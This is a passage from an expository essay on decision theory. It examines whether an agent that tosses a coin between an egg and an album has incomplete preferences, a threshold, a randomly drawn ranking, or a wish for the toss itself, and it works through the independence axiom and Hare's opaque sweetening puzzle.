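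More than one set of functions can represent the same agent. Adding a weighted average of u₁ and u₂ to the set changes none of the agent's preferences, since a lottery with higher expected utility than another under both functions also has higher expected utility under their average. The two functions are enough to produce all seven completions of the agent's preferences, by varying the weight w on u₁ and giving u₂ a weight of 1 - w. If w is below 0.4, the album ranks above all three versions of the egg. It is level with A+ at 0.4, with A at 0.6 and with A- at 0.8. It ranks between A+ and A when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, between A and A- when w is between 0.6 and 0.8, and last when w is above 0.8.

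Aumann had represented incomplete preferences with a single function that respects every strict preference and every indifference. The equal-weight average does this, giving A-, A, B and A+ utilities of 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. But it also ranks the album above the egg, which the agent doesn't. Dubra and colleagues object that nobody could recover the agent's preferences from such a function, because it doesn't show which rankings are the agent's own and which fill gaps.

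An agent with gaps need not satisfy the other axioms. Independence implies that gaps don't depend on the stakes. If the agent has a gap between the egg and the album, it must also have one between a 1-in-100,000 chance of the egg and the same chance of the album, with nothing otherwise. Hill (2016) argues in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* that this is implausible for some gaps.

In Hill's example, a person bets on the colour of the next ball from an urn after seeing fifteen draws, nine of them black. She might accept a small bet on black but be undecided about a large one, even though the small bet is equivalent to a 1-in-100,000 chance of the large one. This violates independence. Her gap comes from doubts about the urn, while our agent's gap concerns the prizes themselves. But an agent could treat prizes the same way and be decisive only when little was at stake. A set of utility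 functions wouldn't represent that agent.

### Differences too small to notice

Perhaps the agent has one utility function after all but doesn't notice small differences in utility. The psychologist Duncan Luce developed this idea in 1956. In his model, the agent has a utility function U and a fixed threshold δ, and it strictly prefers x to y exactly when

U(x) - U(y) > δ.

Strict preferences of this kind form a *semiorder*. Luce illustrated this with cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but can easily tell the first from the last.

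A threshold can produce the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Let U(A) = 10, U(B) = 10.5 and U(A+) = 11, with a threshold of 0.7. A and A+ differ by 1, so the agent notices the difference and always takes A+. The album, B, differs from each of them by only 0.5, so the agent tosses. This agent also counts as indecisive under Eliaz and Ok's definition, and it can pass Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for a lack of strict preference. They show that a standard model of random choice with a threshold always passes that test. We therefore can't distinguish a gap from a threshold by sweetening the egg once.

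Souring the egg as well does. The coin-tossing agent strictly prefers A+ to A and A to A-, and has no preference between any of the three and the album. No fixed threshold allows this:

1. Since A+ ≻ A and A ≻ A-, both U(A+) - U(A) and U(A) - U(A-) exceed δ, so U(A+) - U(A-) > 2δ.
2. Since the agent prefers neither A+ to B nor B to A-, both U(A+) - U(B) and U(B) - U(A-) are at most δ, so U(A+) - U(A-) ≤ 2δ.
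3. These contradict each other, so no U and δ fit the agent's preferences.

The agent with functions u₁ and u₂ has no such difficulty. It has a gap between the album and each of four versions of the egg, from a dollar less to two dollars more, although it strictly prefers the versions with more money.

But the threshold needn't be fixed. The agent might judge amounts of money precisely and the album only vaguely. We can model this by giving each option a range of values and having the agent strictly prefer x to y only when every value in x's range is higher than every value in y's. If the three versions of the egg are worth exactly 9, 10 and 11, and the album somewhere between 8.5 and 11.5, the agent will toss between the album and each version. The test with three versions of the egg therefore can't rule out this model.

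Sweetening both prizes can. Let B+ be the album and a dollar. Suppose the agent strictly prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. Hare's people have preferences of this kind, and so does the holidaymaker in Bradley's example, who can't decide between a safari and a scuba trip even when one of them comes with $50. If each option had a range of values, with a low end and a high end, then

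low(A+) ≤ high(B) < low(B+) ≤ high(A) < low(A+),

which is impossible because it puts low(A+) below itself. The two weak inequalities come from the missing preferences and the two strict ones from the preferences for the extra dollar. The pair u₁ and u₂ allows this pattern too. If the dollar raises the album's utilities to 3 and 5, there is still a gap between B+ and the plain egg, which has 4 and 1.

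A defender of the single utility function could let the threshold depend on the pair, making it small for two eggs and large for an egg and an album. But this approach can fit any agent that has finitely many options and no cycles in its strict preferences. The defender can number the options so that preferred options get higher numbers, then set the threshold at zero for each pair where the agent has a preference and very high for every other pair. No such agent's strict preferences could then be evidence against the theory, and the utility function would predict nothing that couldn't be predicted from those preferences alone.

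Another way to keep a complete ranking is to attribute the toss to random fluctuations in the agent's judgement. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, consider this defence for people and reply that people's preferences also change systematically with how someone describes the options, which random fluctuation can't explain. The coin-tossing agent's odds are also evidence against this defence. If its judgements of a single utility fluctuated, adding a dollar to the egg would normally make it take the egg somewhat more often, and subtracting a dollar somewhat less often. But it takes the egg half the time in all three cases.

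## The view that the ranking is complete but not yet drawn

An agent with gaps in its preferences can choose exactly as an agent with a complete ranking would if it fills those gaps consistently. Someone who wants to keep the utility function can therefore hold that the agent has one whenever it acts, and that the coin toss determines which one.

### Filling the gaps

In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that a completion always exists. In the wording of *Szpilrajn, Arrow and Suzumura*, every quasi-ordering has an ordering extension. A quasi-ordering is a transitive weak preference relation that may have gaps, and an ordering extension is a completion that also keeps the agent's indifferences. For finitely many options the proof is short:

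1. Take two options with a gap between them, X and Y, and put X above Y. To keep the ranking transitive, also put X and every option weakly preferred to X above Y and every option to which the agent weakly prefers Y.
2. This can't overturn an existing preference. Suppose the agent already had V ≽ W and step 1 put W above V. Then W ≽ X and Y ≽ V, so Y ≽ V ≽ W ≽ X. That gives Y ≽ X, and there was no gap between X and Y after all.
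3. Repeat until no gaps are left.

Step 1 could equally have ranked Y above X, so a coin toss can always decide their order. The remembered-toss agent in effect carries out this proof, one forced choice at a time. With infinitely many options, the repetition never ends, and mathematicians need a form of the axiom of choice to complete the proof.

The theorem doesn't need full transitivity. According to *Suzumura‐consistent relations*, the economist Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that it is enough if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, points out that this condition is also necessary, and gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' abilities only as ranges of marks. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is clearly worse at maths and not clearly better at English. She ranks Bob and Carol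 level because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their ranges overlap in both subjects.

Bradley doesn't think the teacher is irrational. But any completion that keeps her other judgements has to rank Ann above Carol, so if she tossed a coin between them and it favoured Carol, the result would not fit any such completion. The coin-tossing agent has transitive preferences, so this problem never arises for it.

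The outcomes of its tosses must still be consistent, however. Tosses between the album and each of the three versions of the egg can come out in eight ways. Four of these match the four completions without ties, and the other four produce cycles. In one of the cycles, the agent takes the album over A+ and the plain egg over the album, although it prefers A+ to the plain egg. Lahiri (2002) uses Szpilrajn's theorem to derive the general result that a strict relation can be extended to a complete ranking without ties if and only if it contains no cycles.

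None of this shows that the agent has a complete ranking. The theorem guarantees that a theorist can write one down, and usually several.

### One-way utility

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also have a one-way utility function. This function gives a higher utility to any option the agent strictly prefers and equal utility to options it is indifferent between, but a higher utility doesn't always mean a preference. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory of this kind, parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

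An agent that maximises such a function never takes an option when it strictly prefers another on the menu, because the preferred option has a higher utility. But many functions have this property. If there are finitely many options and the agent is never indifferent between any two, one such function gives each option a utility equal to the number of options to which the agent strictly prefers it. A+ then gets 2, the plain egg 1, and both A- and the album 0. Another function gives each option minus the number of options that the agent strictly prefers to it. A+ and the album then get 0, the plain egg gets -1, and A- gets -2. The album is level with the worst egg under the first function and with the best egg under the second, though both functions are consistent with the agent's strict preferences.

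For lotteries, the function must also respect independence. The agent described earlier has two utility functions. On u₁, A-, A, A+ and B (the album) score 3, 4, 5 and 2, and on u₂ they score 0, 1, 2 and 4. Any weighted average of the two with both weights positive is a one-way utility function, but neither u₁ nor u₂ is. The agent strictly prefers the gamble ⅔A+ + ⅓B to the plain egg (A), but both score 4 on u₁, so an agent that had drawn u₁ might take the egg. To rule this out, it would have to draw from the averages, for example one with nine tenths of the weight on u₁ and one with nine tenths on u₂. These rank the four sure prizes just as u₁ and u₂ do.

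Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as two do here, or under a stronger continuity condition. Aumann published another correction in 2019.

### Drawing a utility function

In a *random utility model*, the agent selects the utility function, rather than the theorist. The agent draws the function from some probability distribution and takes the best option according to it. *Random Utility* (Strzalecki, 2025) introduces the model after noting that choices are random in experiments on both perception and economic decisions.

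For the egg and the album, two rankings are enough. Suppose the agent draws each with probability one half.

| Ranking drawn | Probability | A+ or A | A or B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | ½ | A+ | A | A+ |
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | ½ | A+ | B | B |

The agent takes A+ over A with probability 1, since both rankings put A+ higher. It takes A over B with probability ½, and A+ over B with probability ½ as well. The coin-tossing agent has the same probabilities. Sweetening doesn't affect the toss because B ranks either above both A and A+ or below both. If the menu contains all three, the agent takes A+ half the time, B half the time and A never, which also matches the coin-tossing agent.

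A random utility model normally has the agent draw a ranking again for every choice, whereas the drawn ranking agent draws once and keeps the result. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) describe a politician who tosses a coin every time he has to take a position, and acts as a firm republican or a committed socialist depending on how it lands. One day he wants to outlaw abortion and the next he wants the government to pay for clinics. His behaviour fits a random utility model perfectly, but most people would still call him inconsistent. If he had tossed the coin once, on entering politics, and stuck to the result, that complaint would no longer apply.

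Ok and Tserenjigmid also propose a test of whether random choices are coherent. For a given fraction, the test keeps every option on a menu that the agent chooses at least that fraction as often as its most frequent choice. The agent passes at that fraction if some preference relation, possibly incomplete, would make exactly the kept options acceptable on every menu. The coin-tossing agent passes at every fraction, because the kept options are always the ones it chooses half the time or always, and a preference for A+ over A, with neither egg ranked against the album, accounts for all of them. Drawing one of two rankings at random therefore counts as fully coherent, but the preference relation that explains the choices is incomplete.

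### Why noise around one utility function doesn't fit

The drawn ranking is easy to confuse with random fluctuation in how the agent judges a single utility function. The standard version of that idea is the *logit* model, in which

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(y) - u(x))).

The larger the difference in utility, the closer the probability is to 1, and if the utilities are equal it is ½. The coin-tossing agent takes the egg over the album half the time, so they have the same utility in the model. A+ must then beat the album as often as it beats the plain egg. For example, if A+ beats the plain egg 99 times in 100, its utility is about 4.6 higher than the egg's, and it must also beat the album 99 times in 100. But the agent takes A+ over the album only 50 times in 100.

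Changing the formula won't help if the probability of choosing the first option still depends only on the two options' utilities and rises with the first option's utility. This assumption is called simple scalability, and the psychologist Paul Slovic described it as part of most theories of choice. He noted that it lends support to the "coin flipping" hypothesis that people choose at random between options of equal value. But the assumption also makes equal odds a sign of equal value, and the third option shows why that is a problem.

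The same objection appears in two well-known examples. In 1965 Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes reported Savage's example of a boy who wavers between a pony and a bicycle. The boy would certainly choose a slightly better bicycle over the first one, but he would still waver between the better bicycle and the pony. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky used a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and a trip to Paris plus a dollar.

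Tversky's own model, elimination by aspects, handles the dollar differently. Each option has a set of aspects with different weights. The agent picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely, discards every option that lacks it, and carries on until one option is left. Aspects that all the options share make no difference. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* work through the trips, giving Paris and Rome each a weight of 1,000 for what the other lacks and the dollar a weight of 1:

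- Paris beats Rome with probability 1000/2000, or ½.
- Paris plus a dollar beats Paris with probability 1/1, because the dollar is the only difference.
- Paris plus a dollar beats Rome with probability 1001/2001, or about 0.5002 (the slides misprint this as 0.499).

The dollar decides the choice between two trips to Paris but has almost no effect on the choice between Paris and Rome. The model produces this pattern by applying the random element to what Paris offers as a whole, so that the values of both trips to Paris rise or fall together. Logit is also a random utility model, but it gives each option its own independent error, and the coin-tossing agent's choices violate that independence.

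One can still keep a single scale. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, observe that the classic single-scale models ignore how different the options are and impose strong transitivity. Under this condition, if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. A+ always beats A, and A beats the album half the time, so A+ would always have to beat the album.

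In He and Natenzon's model, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their utility divided by a measure of how dissimilar they are. An extra dollar therefore has a large effect on the choice between two nearly identical eggs and a tiny effect on the choice between an egg and an album. This agent behaves almost like the coin-tossing agent, but if the plain egg and the album have equal utility, the egg with the extra dollar has higher utility and must be chosen over the album slightly more than half the time.

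### The shift that a dollar should produce

A drawn ranking usually predicts a slight shift too. Every ranking the agent might draw has A+ above A. Leave out rankings with ties. Then whenever the plain egg beats the album, so does A+, and the only rankings under which A+ wins and the plain egg loses are those with the album in between. So

P(A+ over B) - P(A over B) = P(drawing a ranking with A+ ≻ B ≻ A).

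In the trips example, the difference is 1001/2001 - ½, or 1/4002, which is the probability of drawing a ranking with Rome between the two versions of Paris.

The size of the shift depends on the distribution. If the album is equally likely to land in each of its four places among the eggs, A- beats it a quarter of the time, A half the time and A+ three quarters of the time. The coin-tossing agent has the same odds of choosing each of the three eggs over the album, so if it draws rankings, it must never draw one that puts the album between two eggs.

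A more natural distribution would make the album's place depend on money. In each drawn ranking, some dollar amount would bring the egg level with the album. If this amount follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1,000, adding one dollar to the egg raises its chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points. Tossing a fair coin to settle a gap in preferences produces no such shift, so an observer could in principle tell the two apart. But detecting the shift in Tversky's example at two standard errors would take about 32 million choices from each of the two pairs.

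Even a perfect measurement wouldn't be decisive, because a random draw between utility functions can be arranged to give no shift. For example, an agent might draw u₁ or u₂ with equal probability, with each extra dollar adding 1 to the egg's score on both. The egg and the album tie on u₁ when the egg comes with $2 less, and on u₂ when it comes with $3 more. Between those amounts the agent takes the egg half the time, below them never and above them always. An agent with a gap in its preferences that tosses a fair coin behaves the same way, except possibly at the two end points.

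A shift in the odds wouldn't refute the gap either, because a gap by itself doesn't fix any odds. The agent could have no preference between the egg and the album and still use a coin weighted slightly towards whichever option comes with more money. But a flat ½ does establish that someone who favours the drawn ranking has to accept an odd distribution, one that puts the album either clearly above every version of the egg in the range or clearly below them all. That might be a fair description of an agent that feels torn between two ways of valuing its life, but it looks contrived as a model of ordinary wavering.

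### Same frequencies, different sequences

Frequencies for each pair also leave out how a single agent's choices fit together. Take three options, X, Y and Z, with no preference between any two of them. A fresh toss agent tosses for X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X. The eight possible sets of results are equally likely, and two of them are cycles. In one, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. In the other, all three results are reversed. So the agent produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

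An agent that draws one of the six possible rankings of the three options with equal probability never produces a cycle. In every pair, each option still ranks higher in three of the six rankings. Offered all three, the agent takes each a third of the time, as would a fresh toss agent with a fair three-sided die. Records of only how often each option is chosen from each menu would therefore be identical for the two agents.

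Adding options makes the difference between them larger. Four unranked options form six pairs, which gives 64 possible sets of results. Only 24 of these fit a ranking, so fresh tosses produce a consistent record 37.5% of the time. With five options, this falls to about 12%. An observer could also test separate trios of options, and an agent that tosses afresh each time would get through ten trios without a cycle about 6% of the time.

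The egg and the album give a similar test with only two tosses. The agent prefers A+ to A, the plain egg. If it also takes A over the album and the album over A+, no ranking fits its choices. This happens a quarter of the time if the agent tosses a fresh coin for each of those two choices.

The test doesn't work if the agent remembers its tosses, because it then acts on whatever they imply and never produces a cycle either. But the order of the questions affects its rankings. If the agent tosses for X against Y and then for Y against Z, and X and Y win, it ranks X above Z without a third toss, which puts Y in the middle. Y is also in the middle if both results are reversed. This means Y is in the middle half the time, but it would be there only a third of the time if the agent drew one of the six possible rankings with equal probability. An observer who could rerun the agent with the questions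 in different orders would see a different option land in the middle half the time.

Cycles in an agent's choices don't always distinguish a gap in its preferences from a complete ranking drawn at random. An agent that draws a new ranking for each choice, like the politician, produces cycles just as often as one that tosses a coin when it faces a gap. The test shows whether a ranking lasts from one choice to the next.

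### What the agent would pay to keep both options

How an agent values a menu before choosing from it provides another kind of evidence. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, consider someone who picks a restaurant now and a dish later. She has a reason to prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and salad over one that serves only one of them if she doesn't yet know which she will want, but not if she regards them as equally good and will flip a coin.

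Ahn and Sarver's model values a menu by taking, for each utility function the agent might draw, the score of the best option on it, and averaging these scores by probability. The numbers for the egg and the album are easy to work out if the agent draws u₁ or u₂ with equal probability:

- With only the egg on the menu, the value is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.
- With only the album, it is (2 + 4)/2 = 3.
- With both, the agent takes the egg after drawing u₁ and the album after drawing u₂, so the value is (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

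On this view, if a dollar adds 1 to every score, the agent should pay up to a dollar to have both options on the menu instead of the album alone. An indifferent agent would pay nothing. A gap in the agent's preferences doesn't give it that reason to pay either. If the agent expects to toss a coin in any case, the menu with both prizes is worth the same to it as an even chance of each. That chance scores 3 on u₁ and 2.5 on u₂, while the album scores 2 and 4, so the agent also has a gap between the menu and the album.

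Two conditions connect what the agent anticipates with what it later does. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option. If the agent sometimes chooses an added option, adding it must have made the menu strictly better, unless the agent was only breaking a tie. To rule out a tie, Ahn and Sarver change the options slightly and check whether the agent still sometimes chooses the added one. The coin-tossing agent would presumably still toss if the egg were replaced by a lottery with a 99% chance of the egg and a 1% chance of A-. So if it correctly anticipates drawing a ranking, it must value having both prizes on the menu.

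A refusal to pay is weaker evidence, since the agent may not foresee that it will draw a ranking. Ahn and Sarver allow for this and characterise when an agent overlooks some of its possible future tastes. When it overlooks none, its preferences over menus and its choices from them together determine both the probabilities and the utilities, which neither could do alone.

The model also assumes complete preferences over menus, including menus with one option. Before drawing anything, the agent in the example ranks getting only the album (3) above getting only the egg (2.5). A defender of completeness may welcome this, because the agent can rank the two prizes when it has to commit in advance, even though it is unsure which one it will want.

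### Hidden, indeterminate or created

"Not yet drawn" can describe different situations, and only some of them involve a gap. The ranking may already exist but be *hidden* from the agent, as in the example of the week with the album. It may be *indeterminate*, so that the agent has a complete ranking but there is no fact about which one. Or the draw may *create* the ranking.

If the ranking is complete but hidden from the agent, its preferences have no gap for the toss to fill. The toss only replaces a judgement that the agent hasn't managed to make. Unless the agent values the two prizes exactly equally, a fair coin will give it the one it ranks lower half the time. A toss could still prompt the agent to notice which prize it wanted, but then the coin wouldn't be making the choice.

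The philosopher John Broome has defended an indeterminacy account of "better than", on which it can be vague whether one thing is better than another. To apply the account to preferences, we consider the seven completions of the agent's ranking of the eggs and the album. A statement about the agent's preferences is true if it holds on all seven, false if it holds on none and otherwise indeterminate. "The agent weakly prefers the egg to the album" holds on only some completions, so it is indeterminate. But "the agent weakly prefers the egg to the album or the album to the egg" holds on all seven, so it is true and completeness holds.

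This account also answers the small-improvement argument, which requires that the agent have no strict preference between the egg and the album, and none between A+ and the album. On each completion of the ranking, at most one of these premises is true, because the album can't rank equally with both eggs. So on this account each premise is indeterminate and their combination is false. Someone who accepts a gap says that both premises are true.

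Both accounts use the same set of completions, but they differ over whether the fresh toss agent ever chooses against its preferences. Suppose it takes the album over A+ and later takes the plain egg over the album. No completion makes both choices correct. If the ranking is indeterminate, one of the choices definitely went against the agent's preferences, although it is indeterminate which. If the agent has a gap in its preferences instead, neither choice went against them.

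If the draw creates the ranking, the agent did have a gap beforehand, and the draw closes it for good.

| What is true before the toss | "A ≽ B" | "A ≽ B or B ≽ A" | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking is hidden | true or false, but unknown | true | no |
| The ranking is indeterminate | indeterminate | true | no |
| The draw creates the ranking | false | false | until the draw |
| The agent tosses afresh each time | false | false | always |

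The last row assumes that the gap reading of the fresh toss is correct.

One could distinguish a hidden ranking from a created one by returning the agent to its state before the first choice and letting it choose again. The agent should arrive at the same ranking each time if careful thought uncovers one that already existed, but it should rank the album first in about half the reruns if a fair draw creates the ranking. No similar test would isolate indeterminacy, since its defenders can accept a different result in every rerun and say that each one settles what had been unsettled.

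## The view that the agent wants the toss, and the independence axiom

The first three readings treat the coin as a means of choosing. On the fourth, the agent tosses because it would rather have an even chance of the two prizes than either one for certain.

An observer can test this by offering the toss as a third option. Let T be the lottery ½A + ½B. For example, the executor could toss a coin to pick a claim ticket for either the egg or the album, then seal the ticket in an envelope. Suppose the agent has no coin of its own, so it has to name the egg, the album or the envelope.

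### What each reading predicts

For an expected utility maximiser, u(T) = ½u(A) + ½u(B). If the egg and the album have the same utility, T has that utility too, and so does a toss of any biased coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that the standard theory therefore allows an indifferent agent to toss but never requires it to. An agent with even a slight preference has no reason to mix the worse option with the better one. The theory doesn't fit everyday life very well, because people go out of their way to find a coin and usually want a fair one.

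The agent with the two utility functions u₁ and u₂ has a gap here as well.

| | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| u₂ | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

T scores between the two prizes on both functions, so the agent has no preference between T and the egg or between T and the album. On each function, T's score is closer to each prize's score than the prizes' scores are to each other. With two dollars added, the egg scores 6 and 3, which beats T on both functions, although the agent still can't rank that egg against the album.

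An agent that draws u₁ or u₂ when it chooses will never take T when both prizes are also available, because both functions rank T second. If the choice is only between T and the egg, it takes T half the time. An agent that wants the toss takes T in both cases and would pay a little for it.

| Reading | Choice between T and A | Choice between T, A and B | Pays a cent for T when A and B are free |
|---|---|---|---|
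| Indifference | could take either | could take any | never |
| Gap | could take either | could take any | possibly |
| Drawn ranking | T half the time | never T | never |
| Wants the toss | T | T | always |

The second row has "possibly" because the gap is too wide for a cent to matter, but a dollar is enough. T minus a dollar scores 2 and 1.5, which is worse than the album's 2 and 4, so the agent with the gap won't pay a dollar.

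No agent with transitive preferences that satisfy independence can strictly prefer T to both prizes. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent prefers T to A. Mix each of them half and half with T. By independence, the agent prefers T to ½A + ½T.
2. The agent prefers T to B. Mix each of them half and half with A. By independence, it prefers ½A + ½T to ½A + ½B, which is T.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers T to T, which is impossible.

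The proof doesn't assume completeness, so it also applies to agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that really wants the toss must violate independence or transitivity, and the best-developed theory of such agents drops independence.

### A complete ranking with the toss on top

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with complete and transitive preferences over lotteries. Faced with a menu, the agent considers every lottery it could produce by randomising among the options, and picks the one it likes best. It cares only about the resulting chances of the prizes, not about the toss itself, and sometimes a mixture gives it chances it prefers to those of any single option. The economist Mark Machina suggested this explanation of random choice in 1985.

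Such preferences can come from caution. One of the theory's examples is an agent that has several utility functions and judges each lottery by whichever function gives it the lowest value. A simple version of this rule gives each lottery the lower of its scores on u₁ and u₂. The egg then gets 1, the album 2 and the toss T 2.5, so the agent prefers the toss to either prize. Its preferences are complete because every lottery gets a single number.

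The best coin for this agent is a biased one that gives it the egg 40% of the time. If a coin gives it the egg with probability q, the lottery scores 2 + 2q on u₁ and 4 - 3q on u₂. The lower score is highest when the two are equal, at q = 0.4, where both are 2.8. With a dollar added to the egg, the scores are 2 + 3q and 4 - 2q, which are again equal at q = 0.4. The agent takes the egg 40% of the time whenever the egg comes with anything between two dollars less and three dollars more, which is exactly the range in which the agent with the same two functions and no rule of caution has a gap in its preferences. If the album scored 5 on u₂ instead of 4, the best coin would be fair.

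This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a gap in an agent's preferences from its insensitivity to sweetening. The argument from small improvements assumes that an agent always takes what it strictly prefers. The cautious agent strictly prefers the album to the plain egg, but it takes the egg two times in five because it prefers tossing the coin to choosing either item outright.

The agent's choices from larger menus do reveal that it wants the toss. A common condition on random choice, called Regularity, is that removing options from a menu never lowers the chance that the agent picks any given remaining option. Random utility models always satisfy it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if their agent's preferences are continuous and it ever randomises for a reason other than a tie, it must violate Regularity for some menus. To rule out ties, they make each option slightly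 worse in turn and check that the agent still randomises. The coin-tossing agent presumably passes this check, since it still tosses when either prize is made slightly worse.

For example, a painting might score 2.7 on both functions. Offered the egg, the album and the painting, the cautious agent uses its 40% coin, because the coin scores 2.8. If the executor then withdraws the album, any chance of the egg brings the u₂ score below 2.7, so the agent takes the painting every time. Its chance of taking the egg falls from 40% to zero, because the egg was useful to it only as a hedge in combination with the album.

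An agent with a gap can't behave like this. If it prefers nothing on the larger menu to the egg, the same is true on the smaller menu, so it still sometimes takes the egg. An agent that draws u₁ or u₂ also takes the egg over the painting half the time. Choices involving the painting therefore distinguish an agent that wants the toss from the other two, while the frequencies for the egg and the album alone don't. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) finds that hedging, indifference and incomplete preferences all contribute to people's deliberate randomising, so a test of this kind is useful.

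The theory is easier to accept for gambles over money than for an egg and an album. With money, the agent always takes the larger of two certain amounts and only wants to mix gambles. The model extends to other prizes, as long as the agent respects some partial ranking such as A+ over A. But our cautious agent ranks the album above the egg and still prefers a toss between them to getting the album for certain. Anyone who attributes this preference to the coin-tossing agent has to explain why it would risk getting the worse prize when it could have the better one for certain.

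### After the coin lands

Zollman also objects to wanting a toss because the cautious agent would rather toss again whichever item it got. It valued the toss at 2.5, and if it gets the egg, it has something it values at 1. It would then rather toss again or simply swap the egg for the album. Even with the album, it would rather toss again. It would also have preferred not to learn the result. Zollman's example is a traveller torn between career and family, who would like a friend to toss the coin for him, book one of two flights and not tell him which.

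The coin-tossing agent in our example takes the prize and leaves without asking for another toss, as we would expect if it were indifferent or had a gap in its preferences. A defender of the fourth reading could say that the agent chose a whole procedure and is sticking to it, since a plan of always tossing again would never deliver a prize. That is coherent, but it means the agent acts against the preferences it has when it walks away.

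Some people have a reason to value the toss itself. Zollman describes a parent who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert and tosses a coin to be fair. If we describe his options more finely, so that "concert after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "concert because Dad chose it", the parent may still satisfy independence. But his toss is then no longer a mixture of the two original options, so it doesn't show that he prefers ½A + ½B to A and to B. And the agent has no one to be fair to when it chooses between an egg and an album for itself.

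### Indecision as a wish for a coin

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat an agent that wants to randomise as having a complete ranking. In *Indifference, indecision, and coin-flipping*, Mc Kiernan (2012) instead considers an agent with an incomplete ranking, whose strict preferences and indifferences don't order all its options. He defines indecision as a positive preference for delegating the choice to a least predictable device, which for two prizes is a fair coin. So the agent is indecisive between the egg and the album if it would rather toss the coin than choose for itself.

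This definition needs only one pair of prizes and a coin, whereas Eliaz and Ok need a third option such as A+ to detect indecisiveness. Mc Kiernan criticises their approach in a blog post, *A Madness to Her Method* (2010), using their own example, in which Mrs Watson has to pick one item for her two children to share. One child ranks the items y, z, x and the other x, y, z. She takes y over z because both children prefer it, but tosses a coin between x and either of the others. Her choices match the coin-tossing agent's, with x as the album, y as A+ and z as the plain egg.

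Mc Kiernan complains that Eliaz and Ok don't recognise the coin toss as a third option, and that they seem to think indifference would also lead to a toss. He also considers Mrs Watson's pattern of choice irrational, because a trader could lead her step by step to something she likes less than what she started with. He objects to a model that can find indecision only where there is this kind of irrationality.

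If letting the coin choose is simply the lottery T, an agent that is indecisive by Mc Kiernan's own definition prefers T to both prizes, and the three-step proof shows that it violates independence or transitivity. To avoid this, he would have to say that delegating has some value beyond the chances it gives, perhaps because it spares the agent a decision. The agent with u₁ and u₂ is indecisive by Eliaz and Ok's definition but not by Mc Kiernan's, since it doesn't rank T above either prize. We can't tell from the coin-tossing agent's behaviour as described whether it meets Mc Kiernan's definition.

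An agent with a gap may even have a reason to avoid the coin. *Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that an agent that systematically randomises between options it can't compare may lose money over a chain of decisions, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomising between options it values equally costs it nothing. The loss comes from randomising systematically, so the result is no argument against a single toss. But it suggests that having a gap doesn't require tossing a coin. An agent could lack any preference between the egg and the album and still deliberately take the album.

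### Two boxes and a dollar

Independence rules out wanting the toss, but for an agent with gaps it also has a consequence that many philosophers find hard to accept. Hare presented it as a puzzle about what he calls opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The agent may take one box without looking inside.

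| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ | B+ |
| Right box | B | A |

The left box gives an even chance of the egg with a dollar (A+) or the album with a dollar (B+). The right box gives an even chance of the egg (A) or the album (B). Judged by these chances, the left box is clearly better. But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds A+ and the right holds B, and if it landed tails, the left holds B+ and the right holds A. The agent has no preference between the prizes in either case, so it knows before choosing that it doesn't prefer what is in the left box.

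An agent that satisfies independence and transitivity must still prefer the left box. By independence, it prefers ½A+ + ½B+ to ½A + ½B+ because it prefers A+ to A, and it prefers ½A + ½B+ to ½A + ½B because it prefers B+ to B. By transitivity, it then prefers ½A+ + ½B+, the left box, to ½A + ½B, the right box. Both utility functions also rank the left box higher, one by 4 to 3 and the other by 3.5 to 2.5.

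One argument for not caring which box one gets is that an agent may defer to a better-informed version of itself. Hare calls this view Deferentialism. He calls the rival view, which judges options by the chances of the prizes, Prospectism. A review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* describes a version with higher stakes. Someone has no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. If she doesn't know which person is in which place, Deferentialism still allows her to have no preference between the slow rescue and the fast one, because she would have none if she knew who was where.

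In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply that deference to one's informed self can't be a general rule. Suppose one ticket pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows that it won't be indifferent between the tickets once it sees the coin. But it should be indifferent now, because the tickets offer the same chances of A and A+. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be foolish for her to bet.

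They defend Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible prize, the first gamble is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to. This principle requires the agent to prefer the left box. Both boxes have a ½ chance of yielding something at least as good as A, and a ½ chance of yielding something at least as good as B, but only the left box can yield anything at least as good as A+ or B+.

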